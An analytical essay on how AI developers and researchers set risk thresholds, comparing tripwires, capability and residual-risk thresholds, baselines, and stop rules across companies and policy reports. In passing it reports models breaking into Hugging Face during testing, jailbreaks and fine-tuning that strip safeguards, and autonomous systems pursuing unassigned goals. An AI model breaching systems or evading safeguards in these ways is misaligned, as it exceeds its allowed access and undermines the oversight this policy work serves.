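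He answers the complaint that those estimates are speculative by saying that judgement calls are unavoidable and that AI companies are not waiting for a consensus before they build larger systems. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) argues for releasing risk management early and improving it through use, as companies do with products. He adds in the primer that foresight need not be perfect, since many threats call for the same safeguards, such as secure storage of weights. This is a good argument for security, which would probably be useful even if the list of threats turned out to be wrong, but a weaker one for delay. Under his compromise, the sceptic was supposed to bear only the burden of testing, but when the tests are inconclusive and the developer takes precautions anyway, the sceptic bears the burden of those too.

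Enforcement is a larger gap. Karnofsky leaves it out of the paper on tripwires, and in the Carnegie Endowment primer he writes that voluntary promises should not be expected to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He saw these promises as prototypes that companies would try out first. Outside auditors and industry standards would follow, and regulation might become possible after about two years. Until then, a company could include an escape clause releasing it from its promise if a rival without similar commitments was close to building a more capable model. The clause protects a careful company from losing its lead to a careless one, but it makes the promise weakest when competition is most intense.

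He also couldn't promise that the safeguards would be ready in time. If they weren't, he argued, the developer should wait, and the prospect of waiting would push it to prepare. Anthropic's experience supports part of this. The company adopted an if-then policy in September 2023 and credits it with speeding up work on filters that block dangerous requests and answers. In May 2025 it introduced the next level of safeguards at what it considers a reasonable cost.

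Anthropic concluded that one company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. It cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause and turned some of the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, Karnofsky led the revision.

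Williams and Freund also say the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause. They criticized the change at first and still think it makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. But on balance they prefer an open admission to a promise the company would not keep, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and the old policy contained an escape clause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the reversal as a matter of trust and asks how far the company broke its promises.

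One company's record cannot show whether tripwires work. It does fit the view that companies keep to voluntary tripwires when the safeguards are difficult but manageable, and not when the only remaining option is to stop. Karnofsky had hoped that policies like Anthropic's would help build support for regulation strong enough to keep the risks low. Anthropic reports that US federal action on AI safety has moved slowly, while California, New York and the EU have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Requiring developers to publish a framework does not by itself set the tripwires or oblige anyone to wait.

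## Two-stage thresholds and baselines in company frameworks

Six American developers work together on their thresholds in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded and Amazon and Meta later joined. Members must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work and intend to contribute. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), its board has one executive from each company, most of them responsible for policy or public affairs. xAI, Mistral and Zhipu, which also signed the Seoul commitments, are not members.

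The Frontier Model Forum has published two papers on thresholds. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from February 2025, compares the kinds of limit a company could choose. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, a longer technical report from June 2025, mainly describes what the members' frameworks had in common. It leaves open what a company should compare a model's danger with.

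### Which risks belong in a framework

Companies handle most of the harms from AI through ordinary policies. The Frontier Model Forum thinks frontier frameworks are most useful for risks that have four features:

- Heightened marginal risk: the model makes a harm more likely or more serious than existing tools, such as search engines, already do.
- Severity and scale: the harm could hurt a great many people or cost tens of billions of dollars.
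- Credibility: there is a believable path from the model to the harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
- Velocity and irreversibility: the harm could happen too quickly for anyone to respond, or be impossible to undo.

The figure for economic damage is close to the UK government's threshold for a catastrophic event, which is more than 1,000 deaths or costs of tens of billions of pounds. Credibility is harder to judge, because AI has not caused such a disaster before and developers have little evidence about how one might happen. The Forum wants developers to allow for realistic advances in capability without becoming too speculative.

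The requirement of velocity and irreversibility probably excludes the most harms. Like Karnofsky's test of damage potential, it leaves out AI-assisted fraud, because banks could adapt to it. A biased model that thousands of employers use to screen job applicants could do great damage over a decade and still not meet the requirement. Raman and colleagues include large-scale discrimination among their intolerable risks. They object that focusing narrowly on the misuse of advanced capabilities sidelines companies' accountability for slower harms to society. The Forum answers that companies have other policies for those harms, which is true, but those policies do not usually include a point at which the company must stop.

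By June 2025 there was broad agreement on three areas of danger, and each Forum member's framework covered at least two of them. The first is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where the main worry is that people with few resources could do what only well-resourced groups can do now. The second is advanced cyber threats, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. The third is advanced autonomous behaviour, which includes systems that pursue goals nobody gave them or that speed up AI research faster than governments can respond. The Forum describes the third area as entirely novel, with no established way to assess it. Persuasion is not among the three, although Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation.

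### From capability to residual risk

The members' frameworks typically contain two thresholds, which a company applies in order. The first, an enabling capability threshold, is an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the company released the model without extra safeguards. Crossing it leads to a closer risk assessment and perhaps stronger security. The company then applies a residual risk threshold to decide whether the model, with its safeguards, is safe enough to release or train further.

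Suppose a company sets its enabling capability threshold at the ability to let people with no hacking experience break into a well-defended industrial network. It gives 40 novices internet access and a simulated network to attack, and gives half of them the model as well. Two of the 20 without the model get in, compared with 11 of the 20 with it. The model has crossed the threshold, so the company trains it to refuse such requests, filters its output and monitors accounts. It then repeats the trial with 20 new novices using the safeguarded model, and three of them get in. Professional testers need a week to find a jailbreak, and the monitoring system flags them soon afterwards. The company might reasonably decide it can sell access to the model on its own servers.

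The company could reach a different decision about another use of the same model. If it published the weights, users could remove the safeguards, and the success rate would presumably return to about 11 in 20. If it only wanted to continue training, it would care less about refusals and more about whether someone could steal the weights or the model could do damage on the company's own network. Meta's framework accounts for this difference by rating a model's risk as moderate, high or critical for a particular kind of release (closed, limited or open).

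The example also shows why residual risk is hard to express as a number. In groups of 20, the difference between two successes and three could easily be chance, and volunteers' results are a poor guide to what determined criminals would achieve. The members' wording is correspondingly loose. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Amazon does give one example that testers could check, namely whether the safeguards stop malicious users from reliably getting the dangerous capability out of the model.

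If a company underestimates a model's capability, the mistake can go uncorrected, because a model judged to be below the enabling threshold never gets a residual risk assessment. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), such a model counts as an acceptable risk for both further development and release. The company sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn it if a model might cross the enabling threshold before the next full assessment.

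In its issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum ranks compute, capability and risk thresholds much as Koessler and colleagues do, and adds practical reasons. Better algorithms have made it possible to build dangerous systems with less computation than people expected, so a compute threshold could miss small dangerous models and overload evaluators with large harmless ones. Risk thresholds would require the kind of accident data that aviation regulators have, as well as agreement among companies, governments and others on how much harm is acceptable. The Forum therefore prefers capability thresholds as a compromise.

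Unlike Koessler and colleagues, the Forum would postpone setting risk thresholds until robust methods of estimating risk exist. This is understandable, but a company that waits still tolerates some level of risk, and outsiders have to guess that level from words like "sufficiently".

The Forum also sees promise in outcome-based thresholds, the approach Meta adopted. The company starts from a catastrophe it wants to prevent, describes scenarios in which someone could cause it, and tests whether the model could "uniquely enable" one of them. Whether a model does so depends on what else people could use, so the company needs a baseline.

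### Fixed and marginal baselines

A company with a fixed baseline compares every model with conditions at one date, such as 2023. A company with a marginal baseline assesses what a model adds to everything people can already use when it is released, possibly including other AI models. Suppose one company releases a model that doubles the yearly chance of a certain attack, and a rival then releases an equally capable one. The two models are equally dangerous against a fixed 2023 baseline, but the rival's adds almost nothing against a marginal baseline because attackers could already use the first.

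The Frontier Model Forum warns that marginal baselines can lead to "risk creep", in which many small increases add up to a large one. To take some invented figures, suppose that ten releases each add 5% to the existing risk:

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

The risk is now about 63% higher than at the start, although nobody approved an increase of more than 5%. A fixed limit of 20% above the starting level would have stopped the fourth release, which brought the total increase to about 22%. Without that limit, the fifteenth release would bring the risk to more than double its original level.

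This calculation assumes that each new model makes attackers more capable. If ten companies release equally good models with equally good safeguards, most attackers gain little from having a choice, and blocking the tenth release would achieve almost nothing. Creep is more likely when each model is slightly better than the last, which is how AI companies normally improve their products.

A single release can also shift the baseline against which every company measures marginal risk. If a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, its rivals' similar models add much less to the risk, so the rivals may be able to relax their protections without breaching their frameworks. A danger could become so widespread that it no longer met the Forum's requirement of heightened marginal risk.

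In June 2025 the six members made the comparison in different ways:

| Company | What it compared a model with |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Publicly available research and existing tools |
| Anthropic | The situation in 2023, when assessing risk before safeguards |
| Google | Other widely available models, when deciding whether to adjust security levels |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models |
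| Microsoft | Available tools and information, including open-weights models |
| OpenAI | Similar systems that rivals had released without comparable protections, when deciding whether to adjust safeguards |

The Forum gives three arguments against fixed baselines. A fixed baseline could hold a company back while competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. A company might be unable to keep to one for long unless the whole industry, or governments, adopted common standards. Threats also change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI.

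Raman and colleagues argue the opposite in the Berkeley report. They accept that comparing a new model with other available models can be useful, but not as the only comparison. With more models appearing every year, a baseline that includes them could easily let the total risk grow exponentially. They worry most about open-weight models, which developers cannot withdraw the way they can closed ones. They therefore say a developer should not justify an open release by its small difference from the previous one, and call doing so "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

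They would instead compare people who have the model's help with people who have no AI assistance. This largely answers the Forum's point about changing threats, since a company could still account for changes such as cheaper laboratory equipment without including other AI models in the baseline. The competitive argument is harder to answer. A company that loses customers by being strict has not made its model more dangerous, but if strict companies fall behind, less careful ones will build the most capable models. Both arguments could be right, because the Berkeley argument is about total risk and the Forum's is about what one company can sustain.

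Anthropic's policy in mid-2025 combined them reasonably. It judged how dangerous a model was before safeguards against the fixed 2023 baseline, and considered competitors only when deciding what protection to require. A company that does this can still lower its safeguards, but it can't describe a growing danger as a constant one. The Forum suggests another compromise, in which developers promise to be at least as strict as the current industry standard and share enough about their safeguards for others to check. This would prevent one company from falling behind its peers, but all of them could still become laxer together.

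### Pausing and competitor clauses in 2026

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have replaced the frameworks that the Forum surveyed. OpenAI had announced that it would revise its April 2025 framework, but still used that version to assess a model called Astra in September 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the commitment to pause that the company dropped in February 2026. An escape clause let the company reconsider the required safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to remain more careful than that rival and call for regulation.

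The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July 2026 and reverses this arrangement. Anthropic used to promise to wait unless a rival went ahead carelessly. It now promises to wait in only two cases, both limited to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

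These conditions do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the case that most worries people. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances but does not promise to. It argues that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor, one of its executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is a serious argument, but it depends on Anthropic's judgement that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading developers, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing that.

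Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its current protections against known chemical and biological weapons whatever other companies do. If it concludes that AI systems such as its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by what competitors are doing, it must publish an analysis of those competitors' capabilities and safeguards and of the benefits of continuing. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total. This would make a gradual rise in risk visible, but no fixed limit would stop it.

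OpenAI's rules on stopping are stricter on paper. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. According to the Forum, OpenAI must first confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism when the framework came out.

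The condition about overall risk may not be hard to meet. If a rival's unprotected model is as capable as OpenAI's, attackers already have what they need, and relaxing the safeguards on OpenAI's model might add little risk. The promise to stay stricter than the rival sets a minimum, but if several companies had the same clause, they could all end up with safeguards only slightly stricter than those of the least careful developer.

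OpenAI applied the rule on development in August 2026, after determining on the 7th that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have Critical cyber capabilities. In a statement included in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. Axios thought this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. OpenAI made this commitment before it was certain of the Critical rating, which it confirmed on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

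OpenAI had another reason to slow down, because its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing in July. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in mid-August, and many other jobs involving Astra had to wait for more secure computing systems. New monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it checks. OpenAI wrote that it needed to go beyond the existing framework. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and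 then to release.

Google DeepMind states conditions for accepting a model's risk and makes no comparable promise to pause. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, the company must judge that deployment safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable before it releases the model externally. It can use the model internally or develop it further without that judgement, but security for the weights must be adequate. The company may consider security adequate if, for example, it matches that of similar models elsewhere or the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

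Other companies' behaviour is now part of the test for release. Google DeepMind says that if other public models are similarly capable and "have few mitigations", its own release probably adds little risk. In the version of its framework that the Forum surveyed, the company said that adopting its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It could also adjust its security levels if a model was no more capable than widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Under the current release rule, other models' record of past harm is one of several considerations. Raman and colleagues' warning applies here, because an unprotected rival model makes the next release look safer however large the total risk has become.

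In April 2026, Google DeepMind tightened its framework in another way by adding tracked capability levels, which trigger safeguards for some significant risks before a model reaches a critical level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on Substack, calls the new version an improvement overall but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

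A company's commitments do not always predict what it will do. Anthropic's conditions for a delay are narrow, yet in November 2026 it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company delayed the training "proactively" and not because of an incident. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers it infeasible and undesirable to stop AI development altogether. Voluntary delays like this one are encouraging, but a company may choose not to delay next time.

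### Companies as judges of their own limits

The companies set their own thresholds and decide whether a model has crossed them and whether the safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision. Competitor clauses require a company to judge its rivals, often without seeing their models or safeguards. Anthropic admits it will in many cases not have enough information to know whether its conditions for a delay apply.

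A company can also change a threshold while its models are getting closer to it. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision clarifies that a model does not cross the threshold if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement and has found this difficult to define. That explanation may well be right, and Anthropic published it with the change. But when a company writes the threshold it has to obey, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a clarification is honest or just suits the company.

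The companies' best defence is that they know their models better than anyone else and that no regulator had set limits when they began. This justifies letting them write the first drafts, but not letting them decide how much danger other people should accept. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that this decision requires public discussion and "appropriate governance structures". Anthropic goes further and says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are adequate.

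## Safety margins and graded risk levels

Raman and colleagues want outsiders to decide how much danger is acceptable, and they want the limit to lie well short of disaster. Raman and colleagues define intolerable risks as risks of severe harm to public safety or human rights, of inequality or economic loss, or of "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The harm may come from deliberate misuse, from a fault in the model, or from a chain of smaller failures that nobody intended. They apply the definition to eight categories, which they do not regard as a complete list:

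- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- model autonomy, meaning the loss of human oversight
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception
- toxicity, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent
- discrimination
- socioeconomic disruption

Neither Karnofsky's tripwires nor the Beijing red lines cover toxicity, discrimination or socioeconomic disruption. The Berkeley team's November 2024 working paper was also narrower, and reserved "intolerable" for malicious uses of dangerous capabilities. Comments on that paper, a workshop in December and the second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI persuaded the team that the most likely serious harms would build up gradually, as institutions adopt AI in critical areas such as healthcare. The final text therefore adds harms that no capability test would reveal, because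 they depend on how people use a model.

### Detectable, substantial and severe effects

Raman and colleagues grade a model by how much it adds to a danger. A detectable effect is one that evaluators can measure, even if small, such as a 10% gain in the accuracy of an attack plan. In the weapons case, a severe effect means the model brings a non-expert up to the level of a human expert. A substantial effect lies between the two. Raman and colleagues define it only as "something greater than detectable", but suggest that halfway to expert level would be a sensible limit for models whose weights the developer intends to publish.

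Suppose that novices with internet access score 20 out of 100 on a laboratory planning test and experts score 80. A model has a severe effect if it raises novices to 80, and the limit is 50. Now suppose the evaluators underestimate every model by 15 points, because they try less hard than a determined criminal would. A model they measure at 45 would really bring novices to 60, which is over the limit but still well short of expert level. If the limit were 80, a model measured at 75 would pass and bring novices to 90. The margin works as long as

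underestimate < severe level − limit

which here means an error of less than 30 points. Nobody knows how large the error is, so "halfway" is a judgement and not the result of a calculation.

The limit is set above the smallest detectable effect because a large enough trial can detect a trivial one. A company that had to stop whenever it measured any effect would have a good reason to run small, insensitive trials. Small gains should instead lead it to test more widely and work on safeguards before the effect becomes substantial.

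Chance also affects the results. Raman and colleagues say a developer could compare the limit with either the average gain or the upper end of its confidence interval. In the example, where the limit is a gain of 30 points, a model with an average gain of 22 and an interval from 10 to 34 passes on the average but fails on the upper end. They would then want a larger trial. If the average stayed the same with four times as many participants, the interval would shrink to roughly 16 to 28 and the model would pass both ways.

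Risk labels can mean different things to different organisations. In an early evaluation, Anthropic used "substantial" for a model that brings non-experts up to expert level, which the Berkeley scale classes as severe. Two organisations could therefore adopt the same wording for a threshold and stop at quite different models. Numbers reduce this ambiguity, and the Berkeley report gives one for weapons, an increase of 25 percentage points.

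### Why leave a margin

Besides uncertain measurements, Raman and colleagues point to unreliable safeguards. When they wrote, users could bypass virtually all safeguards with jailbreaks or remove them by fine-tuning (training the model a little further on new data). They conclude that some thresholds should ignore safeguards, which is stricter than the two-stage method in company frameworks. In the earlier example of novices attacking an industrial network, 11 of 20 succeeded with the bare model and three of 20 with the safeguarded one. A company would base its release decision on the three successes, but under a threshold that ignores safeguards it would have to use the 11.

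Open-weight models need a wider safety margin because the developer cannot monitor or withdraw them, and because users can add abilities as well as remove protections. Fine-tuning is also getting cheaper, and several models working together can outperform any one of them. A model that is safely below the limit at release could therefore exceed it two years later, even if the developer changes nothing.

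The right safety margin also depends on how quickly people can defend themselves. The Berkeley team would set a firm limit earlier for biological and similar weapons than for cyberattacks, because a software patch is usually cheaper and faster than a physical defence.

A safety margin can rule out useful models. In the example above, a model that raised novices to 55 would exceed the limit even though it made nobody an expert, and people would lose any benefits it could have brought. Raman and colleagues accept this and ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. This caution is easier to defend for a pandemic than for the milder harms on their list.

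### Absolute risks and conditional thresholds

The Berkeley report is less clear about what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. It describes intolerable risks as "absolute" and calls for every reasonable effort to avoid them, regardless of any benefits. But elsewhere it says that crossing some thresholds does not warrant an immediate halt and may only require stronger risk management.

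The two statements are compatible if a model can cross the threshold without posing an intolerable risk. In an example from Raman and colleagues, a model teaches novices about weapons. The risk might be tolerable if the novices had almost no chance of obtaining the materials, but Raman and colleagues set the threshold low because they lack reliable estimates of that chance. Halting a model that crosses the threshold would therefore sometimes be an overreaction.

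The report does not keep to this distinction, however. A footnote places any "substantial" increase in capability or risk clearly below the intolerable level, but the weapons case study treats a model that substantially lowers the barriers to an attack as an intolerable risk. The table of recommended thresholds does not indicate which ones require a halt. A company that had crossed one could cite the report to justify either stopping or adding another filter and continuing.

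### Yellow lines, red lines and three zones

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, avoids this problem by giving the two kinds of limit different names. A red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line gives early warning of it. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had already proposed a yellow line, which works much like the early-warning thresholds in the Venice statement. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the framework as a model for other developers to adopt, and says one of its red lines is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents.

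A yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to the outcome behind a red line. Evaluators find such scenarios by considering where the model will run, who or what could cause harm with it, and which capability would make the harm possible. The lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the zones for models whose weights anyone can download. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI and Z.AI, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai.

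| Zone | What a developer may do (2025) | What it may do with open weights (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it | Publish the weights, if the risk stays acceptable even after users modify the model |
| Yellow | Deploy under control, with stronger safeguards | Release in stages or to a restricted group, or host the model on its own servers while it evaluates the weights |
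| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk | Suspend or postpone release |

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) placed 18 models in these zones, none of them in the red zone. Most were yellow for persuasion, and the paper could not rule out that most were yellow for biological and chemical risks. But 13 of the 18 were open models that people could already download, so their developers could no longer control deployment as the yellow zone requires. The placements are probably out of date. In August 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that the indices on the company's separate risk-monitoring platform had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold.

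Tse and colleagues try to address the risks of open-weight models before release by assessing what a well-resourced team could make a model do with further training, rather than how it behaves as published. One such team can remove the safeguards and post the modified model, which ordinary users can then use without any skill. Tse and colleagues therefore think an open model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed one, which is also the Berkeley position. The evidence they cite supports this. In one case, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Filtering such material out of the training data is more durable, though a user can still supply the missing information later.

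Tse and colleagues also let the threshold depend on how much harm "the receiving society" can absorb. The same model might be acceptable in a country that requires DNA synthesis companies to screen orders but unacceptable in one that doesn't. This is reasonable for a service that a company can offer country by country, but published model weights reach every country at once, so a cautious developer would have to set the limit for the least prepared.

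One example of a staged release is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested it first, access then widened, and the company published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Publishing weights is as irreversible after a delay as it is immediately, so the delay reduces the risk only if someone uses it, for example to repair vulnerable software or to decide against publishing.

The zones make the consequences of a breach much clearer than the Berkeley thresholds do. Deciding which zone an open model belongs in is harder, because Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of all the factors and give no figures for combining them.

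### Stop rules and slow harms

A stop rule works well if testers can find the danger before release and holding the model back would prevent the harm. The three categories that distinguish the Berkeley list vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

For toxicity, a model crosses the threshold if it complies with requests for illegal toxic content, or if its output is strongly linked to large-scale violence or human rights violations. The rule on illegal content suits a ban, because evaluators can check whether a model refuses before release, when nobody outside the company can get the content from it. But the rule needs to specify how often a model may comply. Read literally, it would count one success in a million attempts as a breach, and few models could pass while jailbreaks work. Evaluators may not be able to check the rule on violence before release, because the link may become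 visible only after people have been hurt.

A model crosses the discrimination threshold if its bias exceeds acceptable industry standards and either its outcomes or its performance differ substantially between groups. Raman and colleagues suggest regular audits that compare groups, where a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicates little disparity. They add that the ratio means little unless auditors also check people who belong to several groups at once. Suppose a bank's AI approves loans for 60% of 1,000 men and 51% of 1,000 women. The ratio of the women's approval rate to the men's is 0.85, which looks acceptable. But if the AI approves 54% of the 800 younger women and only 39% of the 200 older ones, the ratio for older women compared with all men is 0.65.

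Stopping development of the underlying model would be a clumsy response to this, because the disparity arises from the model's use in lending, and the same model may be harmless when the bank uses it to write letters. A regulator could ban its use in lending instead. Raman and colleagues recommend such bans for sensitive areas where the estimates of risk are too uncertain. Oddly, they measure bias against industry standards even though they distrust industry to set its own limits.

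Socioeconomic disruption is the risk least suited to a stop rule. A system crosses the threshold if it can displace a substantial number of jobs without adequate remedies, such as a basic income, and large groups are left in poverty with no means to subsist. No developer can provide a basic income for a country, and if one company withheld its model, employers could probably buy a similar one elsewhere. The threshold also has no margin of safety, since large groups would already be destitute when a system crossed it. It would also fail another Berkeley test, that evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict, because nobody has said how many jobs are "substantial".

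Company definitions tend to leave out slow harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from "a single incident". A lending model that wrongly cost two million applicants $1,000 each over several years would cause $2 billion in losses, but not from a single incident.

The Berkeley team partly accepts that these harms need different treatment. When the danger comes from the context in which a model is used, as with misinformation, it would let development continue but restrict some uses or require safeguards.

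### Whether breadth weakens the limit

This concession makes it easier to object that the list is too long. If "intolerable" covers both a pandemic and biased lending, and a breach often leads to an audit instead of a halt, companies may start treating breaches as routine. Societies already tolerate much discrimination and unemployment, however wrongly, so the label does not describe how governments behave. The Frontier Model Forum thinks safety frameworks have to prepare for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged, a purpose that favours a short list.

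Raman and colleagues reply that a narrow focus on advanced and "at times futuristic" capabilities neglects existing hazards. They cite research linking biased systems to wrongful arrests, mistaken prison sentences and inadequate healthcare. They also argue that slow damage to democratic norms could change a society as deeply as a single catastrophe. Some companies agree at least in part. Bengio and colleagues found that a minority of company frameworks cover unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation.

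The reply is a good argument for rules on present harms, but not for putting them all under the same rule as weapons. A government can ban an unfair credit-scoring system without calling the model behind it an intolerable risk. There is a strong case for keeping illegal content on the list, because a flat prohibition suits it. There is little reason to include job losses, and doing so probably makes the other limits easier to dismiss.

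### Who should set the limits

Raman and colleagues make a stronger case about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. They draw on the sociologists von Scheve and Lange, who observed that people making a decision see its possible harms as risks, while the people affected see them as dangers. Damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be a catastrophe in a poor one, and a developer in California has no special knowledge of how much harm people elsewhere would accept. Raman and colleagues would therefore have researchers and civil society assess the severity of slower-developing harms, regulators set the acceptable level, and developers show that their models stay within it. Governments would need enough in-house expertise to check developers' claims.

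In support, they cite a survey of experts. They say 51–78% agreed that third parties need to set the thresholds, and almost 97% thought an immediate halt after a breach was technically feasible. The original survey supports a weaker claim. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. One measure was a red line set by a third party, such as a regulator, with preparations to halt immediately after a breach. Between 51% and 78% agreed that it would work, depending on the kind of risk. Since the measure already specified a third party, respondents never compared it with a company setting its own limits.

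The 97% figure is also weaker evidence than it sounds. It appears to be the share of respondents who did not mark the measure as "not feasible", and it applies to the whole measure, not just the halt. At least 91% considered each of the 27 measures feasible, so the question barely distinguished between them. Uuk and colleagues had also asked respondents to assume that the law required each measure, companies implemented it properly and a capable regulator supervised them, which sets aside most of the practical difficulties.

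Experts were more confident about some other measures. Agreement ranged from 70% to 91% for reporting incidents and sharing security information, and from 62% to 87% for independent audits before release. The survey by Schuett and colleagues is better evidence on who should set the limits. It asked directly whether AI companies alone should do so, and respondents firmly disagreed. Uuk and colleagues approached 303 experts, and 76 took part. Only about six of those worked in industry, where people would have to carry out a halt.

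## Biological and chemical weapons

AI companies largely agree on a threshold for biological weapons. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief based on discussions among the Forum's members and outside experts, all six members had adopted slight variations on the same one. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The other three proposals set different thresholds, mainly because they focus on different groups of people.

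| Proposal | Whom the model would help | What crosses the line | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing | Anyone | Substantially greater ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Not stated |
| Karnofsky, basic weapons | A college-educated person without deep expertise | Advice as good as a human expert's, giving a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon | The same person without AI |
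| Karnofsky, advanced weapons | Several moderately resourced state programmes | Results at least as good as those of a well-resourced team of top experts | Such a team in 2023 |
| Frontier Model Forum | People with limited scientific expertise | Significant help in obtaining, producing or deploying a biological threat | Other available resources |
| Raman and colleagues | Malicious users of any skill, but chiefly novices | Substantially more useful information, planning and support | The internet, scientific literature and manuals |

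### Novices, experts and state programmes

Suppose a model has a specialist's knowledge but often makes mistakes. Trained biologists notice most of them, so the model raises a state laboratory's chance of completing a project from 30% to 60%. Novices cannot tell good advice from bad, so their chance rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%. This model is far from Karnofsky's tripwire for non-experts and from the companies' shared threshold, but it may have reached his tripwire for state programmes. It has probably also crossed the Beijing line, which covers help to anyone. Another model might offer only textbook knowledge but explain it patiently and without errors. It could turn a novice into a competent technician but be useless to a state that already employs hundreds of them. It would then reach Karnofsky's tripwire for non-experts but not his tripwire for state programmes.

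Few people know how to make such a weapon, and Karnofsky thinks even fewer of them would want to. An AI model that could advise as well as a human expert would make that knowledge available to anyone who could use it. He thinks such a weapon could plausibly cause trillions of dollars in damage, citing UN figures on the economic output lost to COVID-19.

Karnofsky also worries that a government seeking a secret weapons programme could find it easier and less risky to work with an AI model than to recruit top scientists. More countries might then develop such weapons, which would raise the chance of war or of an accidental release. The safeguards may also have to withstand attackers with a state's resources. As a precedent for testing this tripwire, Karnofsky cites the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory challenged physicists who had just finished their doctorates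 to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

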